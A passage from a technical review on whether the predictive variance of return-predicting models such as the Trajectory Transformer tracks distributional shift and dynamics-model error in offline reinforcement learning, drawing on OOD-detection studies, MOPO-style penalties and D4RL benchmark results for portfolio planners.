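| Half 30, half 110 | 70, 1,600, 22.0 | 62, 1,536, 15.9 | Reverted | Reverted |
| 90% 30, 10% 110 | 38, 576, 20.7 | 62, 1,536, 15.9 | Familiar | Reverted |
| All near 70, standard deviation 5 | 70, 25, 69.3 | 66, 16, 65.5 | Reverted | Reverted |

The penalty works as intended in the top row, where the familiar plan reliably earns 30. The planner rejects the reverted plan whenever the multiplier exceeds 40/1,600, or 0.025. In the next row, 40% of the recorded runs from the familiar state went on to earn 110. The familiar plan's variance is therefore almost as high as the reverted plan's, so the penalty does not change the choice.

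The penalty does harm when 90% of the recorded runs earned only 30. Reversion then gives a fairly narrow prediction, because most of the data are alike, and the penalty steers the planner away from a familiar state with a good chance of success. In the bottom row, all the recorded runs had similar returns, as they might if one consistent policy produced them, which makes the reverted prediction so narrow that the penalty has almost no effect. Rocha and colleagues warn that reversion may be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to question a plausible constant than an absurd number.

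Reversion also changes the predicted mean, which can make a penalty unnecessary. If a familiar plan reliably earns 110 and the prediction for an unfamiliar plan reverts to 70, the planner chooses the familiar plan even without a penalty.

Kang and colleagues used the change in the mean in their experiments on decisions. A network earned 1 for naming the object in a photograph correctly, lost 4 for naming it wrongly, and earned 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. A network that predicts rewards therefore abstains once its predictions revert to this average. It did abstain more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The network became cautious because risky actions had a low average reward, whereas a return model reverts to the average return in the logs, which need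 not be low.

### Searching for inputs that do not revert

Tests usually take OOD inputs from an unrelated dataset, but researchers can find much harder cases by searching for them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) cites earlier work that used gradients or evolutionary algorithms to craft OOD images on which classifiers were highly confident.

A planner's search for high predicted reward could have a similar effect. A reverted prediction has an average mean, so the search tends to discard the plan. It keeps unfamiliar plans whose predictions are mistakenly high, and those are the plans for which reversion has failed. Suppose that reversion works for 95% of unfamiliar plans and that the model confidently predicts a return of 110 for the other 5%. If the planner compares 100 unfamiliar plans and the errors are independent, the chance of at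 least one false prediction of 110 is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

A variance penalty would not remove that plan, because its predicted distribution is narrow.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) shows that softmax entropy detects some unfamiliar inputs much better than others. Its AUROC was 94% when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on photographs of house numbers, but about 51%, close to chance, for networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O consists of photographs of unfamiliar objects, chosen because an existing classifier confidently assigned them to familiar classes. On these photographs, disagreement among three networks did only slightly better, with AUROCs of 55% to 58%.

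Sampling plans from the model, as the Trajectory Transformer does, should lessen this problem because fewer candidates should be unfamiliar, though this is also an inference. In the example, having two unfamiliar candidates instead of 100 lowers the chance of a false 110 to about 10%.

### Why softmax confidence works in part

Pearce and colleagues found AUROCs of 75% to 99% for the softmax in published tests, although many researchers have argued that it has no way to express epistemic uncertainty. Methods designed to capture that uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

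One factor is how training arranges the classes in the final layer. The network pushes the features of each class into a separate cluster and spaces the clusters evenly, which leaves a large area of low confidence between them. To test whether this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of digit and froze the final layer in different arrangements. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with the even arrangement, or with a final layer free to learn, were good at detecting images of clothing as unfamiliar.

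The other reason is that deep networks filter out information that does not help distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar input seldom has the distinguishing features in their usual combinations, so it produces a weaker or unusual signal in the final layer. A weaker signal has the same effect on the softmax as a higher temperature. Kang and colleagues describe a closely matching mechanism. Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the ones it classified most confidently all had features that resembled digits.

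They also estimated how much different causes contribute to detection failures. Across five image datasets, softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and scoring inputs by how unusual their final-layer features were raised it to 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs that fall in areas of high confidence and familiar inputs that are genuinely ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same final-layer features, so no score calculated from the softmax can separate them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet largely avoided this problem, with an average AUROC of 99.5%, but the Trajectory Transformer lacks such pretraining.

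In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs an unavoidable result of training only on familiar classes. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on these features had an AUROC of only 54%. Larger models and ensembles did not remove the underlying problem. A network trained only to predict returns might similarly discard signs that a motion is unfamiliar. The Trajectory Transformer probably retains more of these signs, because it also has to predict every dimension of the next state.

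Pearce and colleagues disagree with Mukhoti and colleagues about how much a softmax can show about uncertainty. In an early version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues called softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty". They start from an ensemble. Its total entropy splits, much as variance does, into the average entropy of its members and a measure of their disagreement. Suppose the total is 0.69 for two inputs, and disagreement accounts for 0.10 of it on input A and 0.40 on input B. The members' average entropy is then 0.59 on A and 0.29 on B. At least one member must be more certain about B, even though the ensemble disagrees more there, and someone with only a single network cannot know whether their network is like that member.

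Mukhoti and colleagues use Dirty-MNIST, a set of digits that includes many ambiguous ones, to illustrate the problem. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for images of clothing it ranged from low to high.

Pearce and colleagues accept that single networks vary more on OOD inputs but expect the networks' average entropy to rise there. They attribute most of the disagreement to strong wording and different datasets, since their own tests used data with little ambiguity. They note that even on Dirty-MNIST, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that feature-based scores outperformed the softmax in Pearce and colleagues' own experiments.

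The two positions are largely compatible. The ensemble argument depends on total entropy being similar for the two inputs. If the total rises along with disagreement, the members' entropy need not fall. But return prediction is more like Dirty-MNIST than clean digits, because many familiar states have uncertain returns. The portfolio planners also rely on a single network. Pearce and colleagues state that their results do not cover regression. Return bins are ordered, so they may not develop the even spacing between classes that helps ordinary classifiers.

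### Tests on transformers

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. Kang and colleagues tested only one transformer, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the Amazon reviews. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that confidence tends to be lower on misclassified inputs, even those from the training distribution, so this selection may have produced part of the apparent reversion.

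A transformer's tendency to revert to a default prediction can also change during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed a model that learned to predict numbers from examples in its context. Until about step 80,000, its predictions on inputs with more than about 30 times the usual variance moved toward a default based only on the general distribution of tasks. By step 130,000, they had moved away from it, and the model had become less accurate on these inputs.

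How well a language model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct depends on the kind of shift. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used the probability of the answer token to make this prediction. In one task, this method scored 0.93 when the prompts became longer but 0.49 when their wording changed.

Robot models that follow spoken or written instructions are a closer parallel to binned returns, because many of them convert continuous actions into discrete tokens and predict a distribution over those tokens (*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, 2026). *SAFE* (2025) found that uncertainty scores based on token probabilities were poor at separating failed robot runs from successful ones, and that methods comparing several sampled actions did better. But a robot can fail at a familiar task, so detecting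 failure is different from detecting shift. The distribution over action tokens may also be wide because several actions would work. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) attributes token-based uncertainty scores mainly to randomness in how the model generates actions, which makes them only indirect evidence about predicted returns.

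## Does the uncertainty score track the error of a learned dynamics model?

A wide prediction on an unfamiliar input helps a planner only if the prediction is also more likely to be wrong. Researchers can check this in simulated control tasks, because the simulator can compute the true next state for any state and action, including those that occur only in a plan. The most detailed studies use a dynamics model, which is a world model that predicts the next state. None of them uses exactly the same score as the portfolio planners, which use the variance of one softmax over rewards or returns, so each result is only as relevant as its score is similar to that variance.

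### The error that a penalty should bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out what an uncertainty penalty would have to measure to guarantee good performance in the real environment. Let $T$ be the real dynamics, $\hat T$ the learned dynamics and $V^\pi(s)$ the real expected return of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The quantity

$$G(s,a) = \mathrm{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathrm{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

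is the amount by which the model overestimates the value of the state that follows action $a$.

Now consider a run that follows the model for $j$ steps and reality from then on. Lengthening the simulated part by one step changes the expected return by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the expected value of $G$ at that step. Adding up all these changes gives the gap between the return $\hat\eta(\pi)$ in the model and the real return $\eta(\pi)$:

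$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over simulated runs.

An offline learner cannot compute $G$ because $V^\pi$ is unknown, but $|G|$ has an upper bound that depends on the model's error. If the dynamics are deterministic and $V^\pi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the predicted and real next states. Without these assumptions, if rewards are limited in size by $r_{\max}$, then $|G|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1.

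The theory therefore asks for a score $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. MOPO subtracts $\lambda u$ from each reward, where $\lambda$ is $\gamma$ times the constant in the bound. A policy's penalised return then never exceeds its real return, and the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

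Here $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of $u$ along simulated runs of $\pi$. It should be small for the behaviour policy, so $\hat\pi$ should do at least nearly as well as that policy.

A very large constant would meet the requirement on $u$ but make the guarantee worthless, so a useful score must also be low for the states and actions that good policies visit. Even a score equal to the true error could penalize plans too heavily. With the total variation bound and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is $99\,r_{\max}$, so an error of 0.01 at one step subtracts $0.99\,r_{\max}$ from a plan's return, almost the largest possible reward for a step.

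In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and use a score that they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. They train an ensemble of networks, each outputting a normal distribution over the next state and the reward, and penalise the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. This score partly resembles softmax variance, because each member's standard deviation comes from the output of one network. But MOPO takes the maximum over several networks, and its score mostly describes the next state.

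The choice of what to predict affects what the spread means. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the log-probability loss on an outcome $y$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and its average is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error of $\mu$. The simulated robots obey deterministic physics, so on inputs like the training data the learned variance estimates the model's own squared error. The variance of a predicted reward-to-go does not have this interpretation, because it also includes the behaviour policy's varying choices.

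### Replacing and removing the penalty

Yu and colleagues then tested MOPO with ensemble disagreement as the penalty, with the model's true error as the penalty, and with no penalty. They used two D4RL medium-replay datasets and two tasks that require unfamiliar behaviour. One task uses data from HalfCheetah learning to run, but gives new rewards for jumping. The other uses data from Ant, a four-legged robot, learning to run straight ahead, but gives new rewards for running at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns over six training runs.

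| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

Learned variance matched disagreement on the D4RL datasets and beat it on both unfamiliar tasks. Each lead is only about twice its standard error, so this is modest evidence that learned variance is better. The evidence that some penalty helps on these tasks is much stronger. With either penalty, the jumping robot earned about twice the 1,809 that the best recorded run would have earned under the new rewards.

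Yu and colleagues conclude that both penalties clearly improve on no penalty, but on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data the average return was the same with MOPO's penalty as without it. The penalty did reduce the standard deviation between training runs there from 429 to 35.

Using the true error as the penalty raised the return on the medium-replay data, but on the jumping task it gave a slightly lower return than using learned variance. A penalty's effect on returns is therefore a poor measure of how well it tracks error.

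On the jumping task, Yu and colleagues also replaced the largest standard deviation in the ensemble with the average one, and the return barely changed (4,166 against 4,141, over three runs). A randomly chosen member would give that same standard deviation on average, so taking the maximum seems to have added little. But they did not test one network that supplied both the predictions and the penalty, and the ensemble also improves the predictions. MBPO, the earlier method on which MOPO builds, has no penalty, yet its return on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data fell from 5,598 to 2,247 when one network replaced the ensemble.

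### Correlation with measured error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely six penalties track the dynamics model's error. They computed all six from the same kind of ensemble, normally with seven members. Member $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\Sigma_i$ for the next state and reward.

- Largest learned variance is MOPO's penalty, the largest $\Sigma_i$ in the ensemble.
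- Largest disagreement is the greatest distance between any two of the means $\mu_i$.
- Ensemble variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.
- Ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the ensemble variance.
- Log-likelihood variance starts from a next state sampled from one member. It is the variance, across members, of the log-probability they give to that state.
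- Leave-one-out divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one member's prediction and the combined prediction of the others.

MOPO's penalty reflects the variance within models, and disagreement reflects the variance between them. By the law of total variance, ensemble variance is the sum of these two variances.

In the first of two experiments, the ensemble was trained on one D4RL dataset and tested on datasets that other policies had collected with the same robot. The second experiment reproduced model exploitation. Policies were trained inside the model without any penalty, and the five whose returns the model overestimated most were used to record runs inside the model. Each state and action from these runs was then loaded into MuJoCo, the physics simulator for these robots, to obtain the true next state. In both experiments, the error was the mean squared difference between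 the predicted and true next states.

The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the error. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks the predictions in exact order of error and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Hopper is a one-legged robot.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
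| Largest learned variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

A planner compares plans, so these correlations are easier to interpret as the share of pairs in which the prediction with the higher score also has the larger error. If scores and errors followed a joint normal distribution, that share would be about 81% for a rank correlation of 0.82 and about 72% for 0.61. On HalfCheetah, all of the better penalties became less accurate when a policy was exploiting the model, which is when their accuracy matters most for planning. Lu and colleagues call the result in that setting relatively poor.

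Learned variance did almost as well as disagreement. This is the best evidence that the spread within individual models can track error, even though researchers usually classify that spread as aleatoric. The deterministic physics probably explains the result. The portfolio planners discard the spread of the predicted next state, so they may be losing useful information about error. HalfCheetah's dynamics model predicts 18 quantities, only one of which is the reward, and it does not predict the reward-to-go.

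The size of a penalty mattered as well as how it ranked predictions. Ensemble variance and ensemble standard deviation rank predictions almost identically, but variance exaggerates the extremes because it is squared. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of simulated runs. Ensemble variance never performed well in their Hopper experiments, but it did better than standard deviation on HalfCheetah. Across 12 datasets, the search selected ensemble standard deviation six times, ensemble variance three times and largest learned variance three times, and never selected disagreement alone. The portfolio planners use variances, so even a score that ranks predictions well could give them penalties of the wrong size on some robots.

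### Model error and distance from the data

Within a simulated run, the error tends to come in spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well each penalty detected the steps with the largest errors. For comparison, they tested how well the same penalties detected the steps furthest from the training data, measuring the distance from each simulated state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair.

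Learned variance detected the worst 10% of errors with an AUROC of 89%, but the most distant 10% of steps with an AUROC of only 76%. Ensemble standard deviation scored 90% and 79%. The difference narrowed for the most extreme 1% of steps, where learned variance scored 92% and 89%.

Alarms for such rare events are mostly false even when the AUROC is high. For the worst 1% of errors, learned variance had an average precision of 0.20, so about four in five alarms were false, averaged over the possible thresholds. These false alarms do little harm when a planner has many good plans to choose from, but when it has few, they may rule out the best one.

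Model error also does not always increase with distance from the data. In one simulated Hopper run, the model made a large error on transitions that closely resembled its training data, but predicted accurately in other states unlike any it had seen. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed partly because of accurate predictions in unfamiliar states, which a penalty on distance would discourage.

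This complicates the hypothesis that predictive variance is a proxy for distributional shift. A score that tracks error is more useful to a planner, but it would be an imperfect measure of shift. The results give some support to the extra weight that the portfolio planners put on later steps, because the median error rose with the number of simulated steps on nearly every dataset, although the error in individual runs often fell back after a spike.

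### A hidden hazard

The penalties in these experiments come from dynamics models that predict one step at a time. Johnson and colleagues used a transformer trained on whole trajectories, which is closer to the Trajectory Transformer. Their test is a grid with a nine-square lake between the start and the goal. In each episode, one lake square is unsafe. The experts who supply the data always know which square is unsafe and avoid it, but the model sees it in only half of the episodes.

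Each training example contains two independent expert paths from an episode with the same unsafe square. As in their pair theorem, the model's uncertainty shows up as a change in its prediction for one path after it has seen another. For a path $y$, the confidence score is

$$C(y) = \frac{\hat p(y)}{\hat p(y \mid y)},$$

the probability of the path divided by its probability after the model has seen another expert take it. The method rejects a path if $C$ differs from 1 by more than 0.05.

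Suppose the unsafe square is hidden and equally likely to be any of the nine. A path over three lake squares is safe in six of the nine cases. If experts take it with probability $q$ whenever it is safe, its overall probability is $\tfrac{2}{3}q$. Seeing an expert take the path proves that it is safe in this episode, which raises the probability to $q$. The score is therefore 2/3, and the method rejects the path. A path around the lake that experts take equally often in all nine cases has a score of 1.

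The comparison methods were ordinary sampling from the model and a search for its most likely path. When the unsafe square was visible, the corrected methods behaved much like the ordinary ones and often crossed the lake. When the square was hidden, the corrected methods rejected the crossings and kept only paths around the lake, whereas a plain imitator would cross at random. Johnson and colleagues give example paths but no detection rates, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not measure its reliability.

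Their experiment with the digits of π shows more clearly why likelihood alone is a poor warning signal. The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but it gave the true statement "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" a probability of only about 0.008, because there are many other ways to describe an eight. It had not learned digit 2506, yet it gave the guess "That's an even number" a probability of about 0.025. Likelihood ranks the guess above the known fact, while the confidence scores, 0.53 for the guess and 0.93 for the fact, reverse that order. Over the whole task, filtering statements by confidence score left fewer false ones than filtering by likelihood.

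The transformer in the lake experiment did not predict returns, but we can infer from the reward rules what a return model would learn. A path straight across the centre earns a return of 20, and a path around the lake earns 19. Because the experts never step on the unsafe square, every recorded crossing reaches the goal. An accurate model of these records would predict 20 for the completed crossing with almost no variance, so a planner that penalised variance would still choose it. But with the unsafe square hidden and equally likely to be anywhere on the lake, that path would hit it one time in three.

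### Detecting unfamiliar situations during a run

Other studies test whether an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation while acting. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses the score most similar in form to the planners' variance. That score is the entropy of a single softmax, taken over actions instead of returns.

They trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and tested whether the entropy was higher in new levels. They expected an agent to become more decisive in situations it had practised. The comparison included the eight agents, out of 40, that reached the maximum score.

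| Detector | Median AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first update | 74 |
| Policy entropy after full training | 63 |
| Autoencoder | 65 |
| Single-generator adversarial detector | 69 |
| Multiple-generator adversarial detector | 65 |

Entropy fell during training, as expected, but it became worse at separating familiar levels from new ones. For the fully trained agents, the AUROC ranged from 52%, close to chance, to 76%. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network drops visual features that do not help it earn reward, which resembles the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues found in image classifiers. A trained agent may also have learned behavior that works in some new levels, in which case its low entropy is justified. The Trajectory Transformer's softmax need not deteriorate in the same way, because the model is not trained to earn a high score.

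The most recent comparison is much larger. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten trained policies in each. They introduced one of four faults a third of the way through the maximum run length: noise in the sensor readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, or a stuck motor. The table shows seven of the detectors. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

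| Detector | Needs the real next state? | AUROC (%) | False alarm rate (%) | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of training states | No | 71.5 | 60.8 | 47.2 |
| Distance from the mean training state | No | 82.7 | 38.5 | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | No | 86.1 | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | 86.4 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| Prediction error of one dynamics model | Yes | 91.1 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
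| Prediction error of a probabilistic ensemble | Yes | 91.7 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | Yes | 95.8 | 12.8 | 11.1 |

ACTI, the new method, compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards in time. It then measures how far the result is from the normal value for that time step and averages this distance over 20 steps. Much of its advantage came from the averaging, and a version that used only the forward model had a similar AUROC.

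The three most accurate detectors in the table compare a prediction with what actually happened. A planner choosing between imagined plans cannot do this, because it has only the model's prediction of the next state. Of the four remaining methods, ensemble disagreement was the best, but only by 0.3 points over an autoencoder that ignores actions and dynamics. None of the 15 detectors uses rewards or predicted returns, so the benchmark does not rank predictive variance.

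These benchmarks also include changes in the environment's dynamics. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish such changes from states that an agent seldom met in training. They argue that the variance of an estimated value can stay low after a change in dynamics, such as a stuck motor, because the agent may be in a familiar state where it was always confident. In D4RL the recorded robot and the test robot obey the same physics, so a planner mainly has to recognise unfamiliar states and actions. The objection therefore applies more to a robot that wears out in use than to the D4RL planners.

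### The missing direct test

A direct test of the proxy would be to plot the variance of a sequence model's predicted reward or return against the error of that prediction. There is no known published example. The closest measurement is by Johnson and colleagues, who found that the variance of one network's softmax greatly overstated its error on photographs.

Lu and colleagues' replay method would suit such a test. A researcher could generate plans with the released Trajectory Transformer, load states from those plans into MuJoCo, and compare the predicted returns with the real ones.

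The comparison would have to use plans from the same time step. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of their 15 detectors separated the later part of a normal run from the earlier part. The variance of reward-to-go is likely to drift too, because fewer rewards remain towards the end of a run.

A test of predicted reward-to-go would also need more than one real run from each state. If $\hat\mu$ is the predicted mean and $R$ the return of a single run, then

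$$\mathrm{E}\big[(R - \hat\mu)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \big(\mathrm{E}[R] - \hat\mu\big)^2.$$

When returns are random, predictive variance can appear to track error closely across many states even if it contains no information about the model's mistakes. Suppose the behaviour policy earns 0 or 90 with equal probability from some state, and the model predicts exactly this. The model is perfectly accurate, but its variance is 2,025, and so is the squared difference between its mean of 45 and any single return. Restarting the behaviour policy many times from each state and averaging the returns would remove most of this effect.

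## Benchmark results when planners use the predicted return distribution

Without a direct test, the main evidence for the portfolio planners is the reward they earn in simulation. Elbaz and his co-authors tested both planners on nine D4RL datasets, which combine three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) with three kinds of data (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert). The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of the search, so both planners use the original Trajectory Transformer weights from the code release *trajectory transformer*.

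### Scores of the two portfolio planners

The table gives the average score on each dataset, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The original search and Wall Street Tree Search have 15 runs per dataset, and Portfolio Beam Search has 30. Elbaz and colleagues report standard errors, which are multiplied here by $\sqrt{15}$ to give standard deviations. Elbaz and Salzman made the same conversion for the original search.

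| Dataset | Original search | Wall Street Tree Search | Portfolio Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 95.0 (0.8) | 94.4 (1.2) | 92.4 (9.5) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.9 (1.6) | 47.6 (0.8) | 46.0 (0.2) |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 41.9 (9.7) | 44.8 (1.2) | 44.5 (1.3) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 110.0 (10.5) | 111.0 (6.2) | 112.5 (0.7) |
| Hopper, medium | 61.1 (13.9) | 67.0 (18.2) | 74.5 (6.0) |
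| Hopper, medium-replay | 91.5 (13.9) | 94.2 (10.1) | 95.6 (9.7) |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 101.9 (26.3) | 107.0 (5.8) | 108.9 (0.8) |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.0 (10.8) | 82.1 (3.1) | 79.8 (5.4) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 82.6 (26.7) | 86.1 (14.7) | 87.6 (5.7) |
| Average | 78.9 (12.7) | 81.6 (6.8) | 82.4 (4.4) |

These standard deviations measure how much the agent's actual scores vary between runs. They are separate from predictive variance, which the planner computes before it acts.

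Both planners have a higher average score than the original search, and their scores vary less. Wall Street Tree Search raised the average by 2.7 points, with risk aversion $\delta$ set between 0.1 and 2 depending on the dataset. Portfolio Beam Search raised it by 3.5 points and cut the average standard deviation by about two thirds, using $\delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ on eight of the nine datasets. Elbaz and Salzman conclude that the results show "the effectiveness of our approach in addressing distribution shift".

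The paper also includes the Bootstrapped Trajectory Transformer, which improves the training instead of the search by having the model generate some of its own training data. It averages 81.9, with a standard deviation of 8.6. It beats Portfolio Beam Search on five datasets, ties on one and trails on the three Hopper datasets. Without the medium-expert data, it averages 71.8 and Portfolio Beam Search averages 71.3. Better training can therefore raise the average score about as much as the portfolio search does, but with less steady scores.

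### How firm the gains are

The baseline score for Hopper's medium data is 67.4 in the 2022 paper and 61.1 in the 2025 paper. The Trajectory Transformer scored 67.4 with uniform bins and 61.1 with quantile bins. The other eight baseline scores in the 2022 paper all come from the quantile version, so the 67.4 is probably a copying error. The 2022 paper's printed average of 78.9 also matches the quantile version, but the nine scores it lists average 79.6.

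Taking those rows at face value lowers the average gain of Wall Street Tree Search from 2.7 points to 2.0. The mistake understates the planner's results, showing a gain of 5.9 points on Hopper's medium data as a loss of 0.4.

Chance is a larger concern. If the runs are independent, the 2.7-point gain has a standard error of about 1.5, and the change does not exceed twice its standard error on any single dataset. Portfolio Beam Search's 3.5-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But the Hopper medium dataset accounts for 42% of that gain, and without it the average gain is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.5.

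Elbaz and Salzman say their planner did worse than the original search only on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. Their table also shows a drop from 46.9 to 46.0 on HalfCheetah's medium dataset. The drop is small, but scores on that dataset vary so little that it is slightly more than twice its standard error.

Tuning may have raised Wall Street Tree Search's scores. Elbaz and colleagues use four different values of $\delta$ but do not describe a procedure for choosing the value before testing. If they tried all four on Walker2d's medium-replay data and the true scores were equal, a standard error of 3.8 points means the best result would overstate the true score by about 3.9 points on average, which is more than the reported gain of 3.5. Portfolio Beam Search is less open to this bias because it mostly uses one setting.

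### Rare failures and steadier scores

A few failed runs can account for most of a standard deviation. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the original search has a mean of 101.9 and a standard deviation of 26.3 over 15 runs. A single early fall could produce similar figures. If 14 runs had scored 109 and the walker had fallen almost immediately in the other, scoring 2.5, the mean would be 101.9 and the standard deviation 27.5. The actual scores may be different.

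Portfolio Beam Search scored 108.9 on the same data with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so none of its 30 runs can have failed badly. If the true failure rate were one in 15 under both searches, the chance of 30 runs without a failure would be

$$(14/15)^{30} \approx 13\%.$$

This matters for the overall result because Walker2d's medium-expert and medium-replay data together supply 62% of the reduction in the average standard deviation.

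The reduction is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it appears on most datasets. The standard deviation fell on eight of nine datasets with Portfolio Beam Search and on seven with Wall Street Tree Search. If a rise and a fall were equally likely on each dataset, eight or more falls would occur about 2% of the time.

Differences between trained models may explain part of why the planners' scores have a lower average standard deviation (4.4) than those of the original search (12.7). The published scores of the original search come from five separately trained models per dataset, with three runs each, while the code release offers one trained model per dataset. If the planners used only that model, their scores vary only between runs, while the baseline scores also vary between models. On average, a standard deviation of 11.9 between models would be enough to account for the whole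 difference. The release also includes 15 runs of the original search for each downloadable model, which would be a fairer baseline.

Elbaz and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem in their plots, since they report running both searches with the same weights for them. They computed 95% confidence intervals for the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Wall Street Tree Search had narrower intervals, centred on higher scores, for all three. A few failures have little effect on the interquartile mean, so they probably do not explain the whole gain. The best-supported conclusion from the two papers is that a portfolio search gives steadier results than the original search with the same model.

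### Separating the possible causes

Neither paper measures distributional shift. Elbaz and his co-authors report the agents' scores, but not how far the chosen plans strayed from the data or whether the predictive variance was higher when they did. Steadier scores would be expected if the penalty detected shift, but they could also have other causes.

One possible explanation for the gains is that the variance penalty prevents falls in familiar states. A fall ends a run in Hopper and Walker2d, but HalfCheetah runs continue even if the robot lands on its back. With Portfolio Beam Search, the average score changed by −0.3 points on HalfCheetah, +6.7 on Hopper and +4.3 on Walker2d. A planner that avoids states from which the behaviour policy often fell would show this pattern even if its variance contained no information about unfamiliar states. But unfamiliar states can also cause falls, so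 the pattern would also fit a penalty that works by avoiding unfamiliar states.

Portfolio Beam Search adds the variance penalty, the similarities between plans and the random draw with replacement to the search all at once, and Elbaz and Salzman report no experiment that removes them one at a time. Changes to planning can improve a fixed model's results without a variance penalty. *M^3PC* (2025) used a pretrained trajectory model as both policy and world model, and its planning procedure improved D4RL results without further training.

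Wall Street Tree Search does not use the similarities, yet it achieves about 70% of the other portfolio planner's reduction in average standard deviation. Most of the reduction therefore does not seem to depend on using the similarities to encourage variety. The comparison is imperfect because the planners also differ in risk aversion and number of runs.

Elbaz and colleagues varied $\delta$ on Walker2d's medium-replay data, with ten runs for each value. Lower values allowed higher scores but increased the risk of failure. This suggests that $\delta$ controls a trade-off between reward and reliability. The mechanism remains unclear, because a higher $\delta$ also spreads the search over more plans.

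Four versions of the search, all using the same weights, would separate these effects.

| Version | Variances | Similarities | Effect isolated by comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
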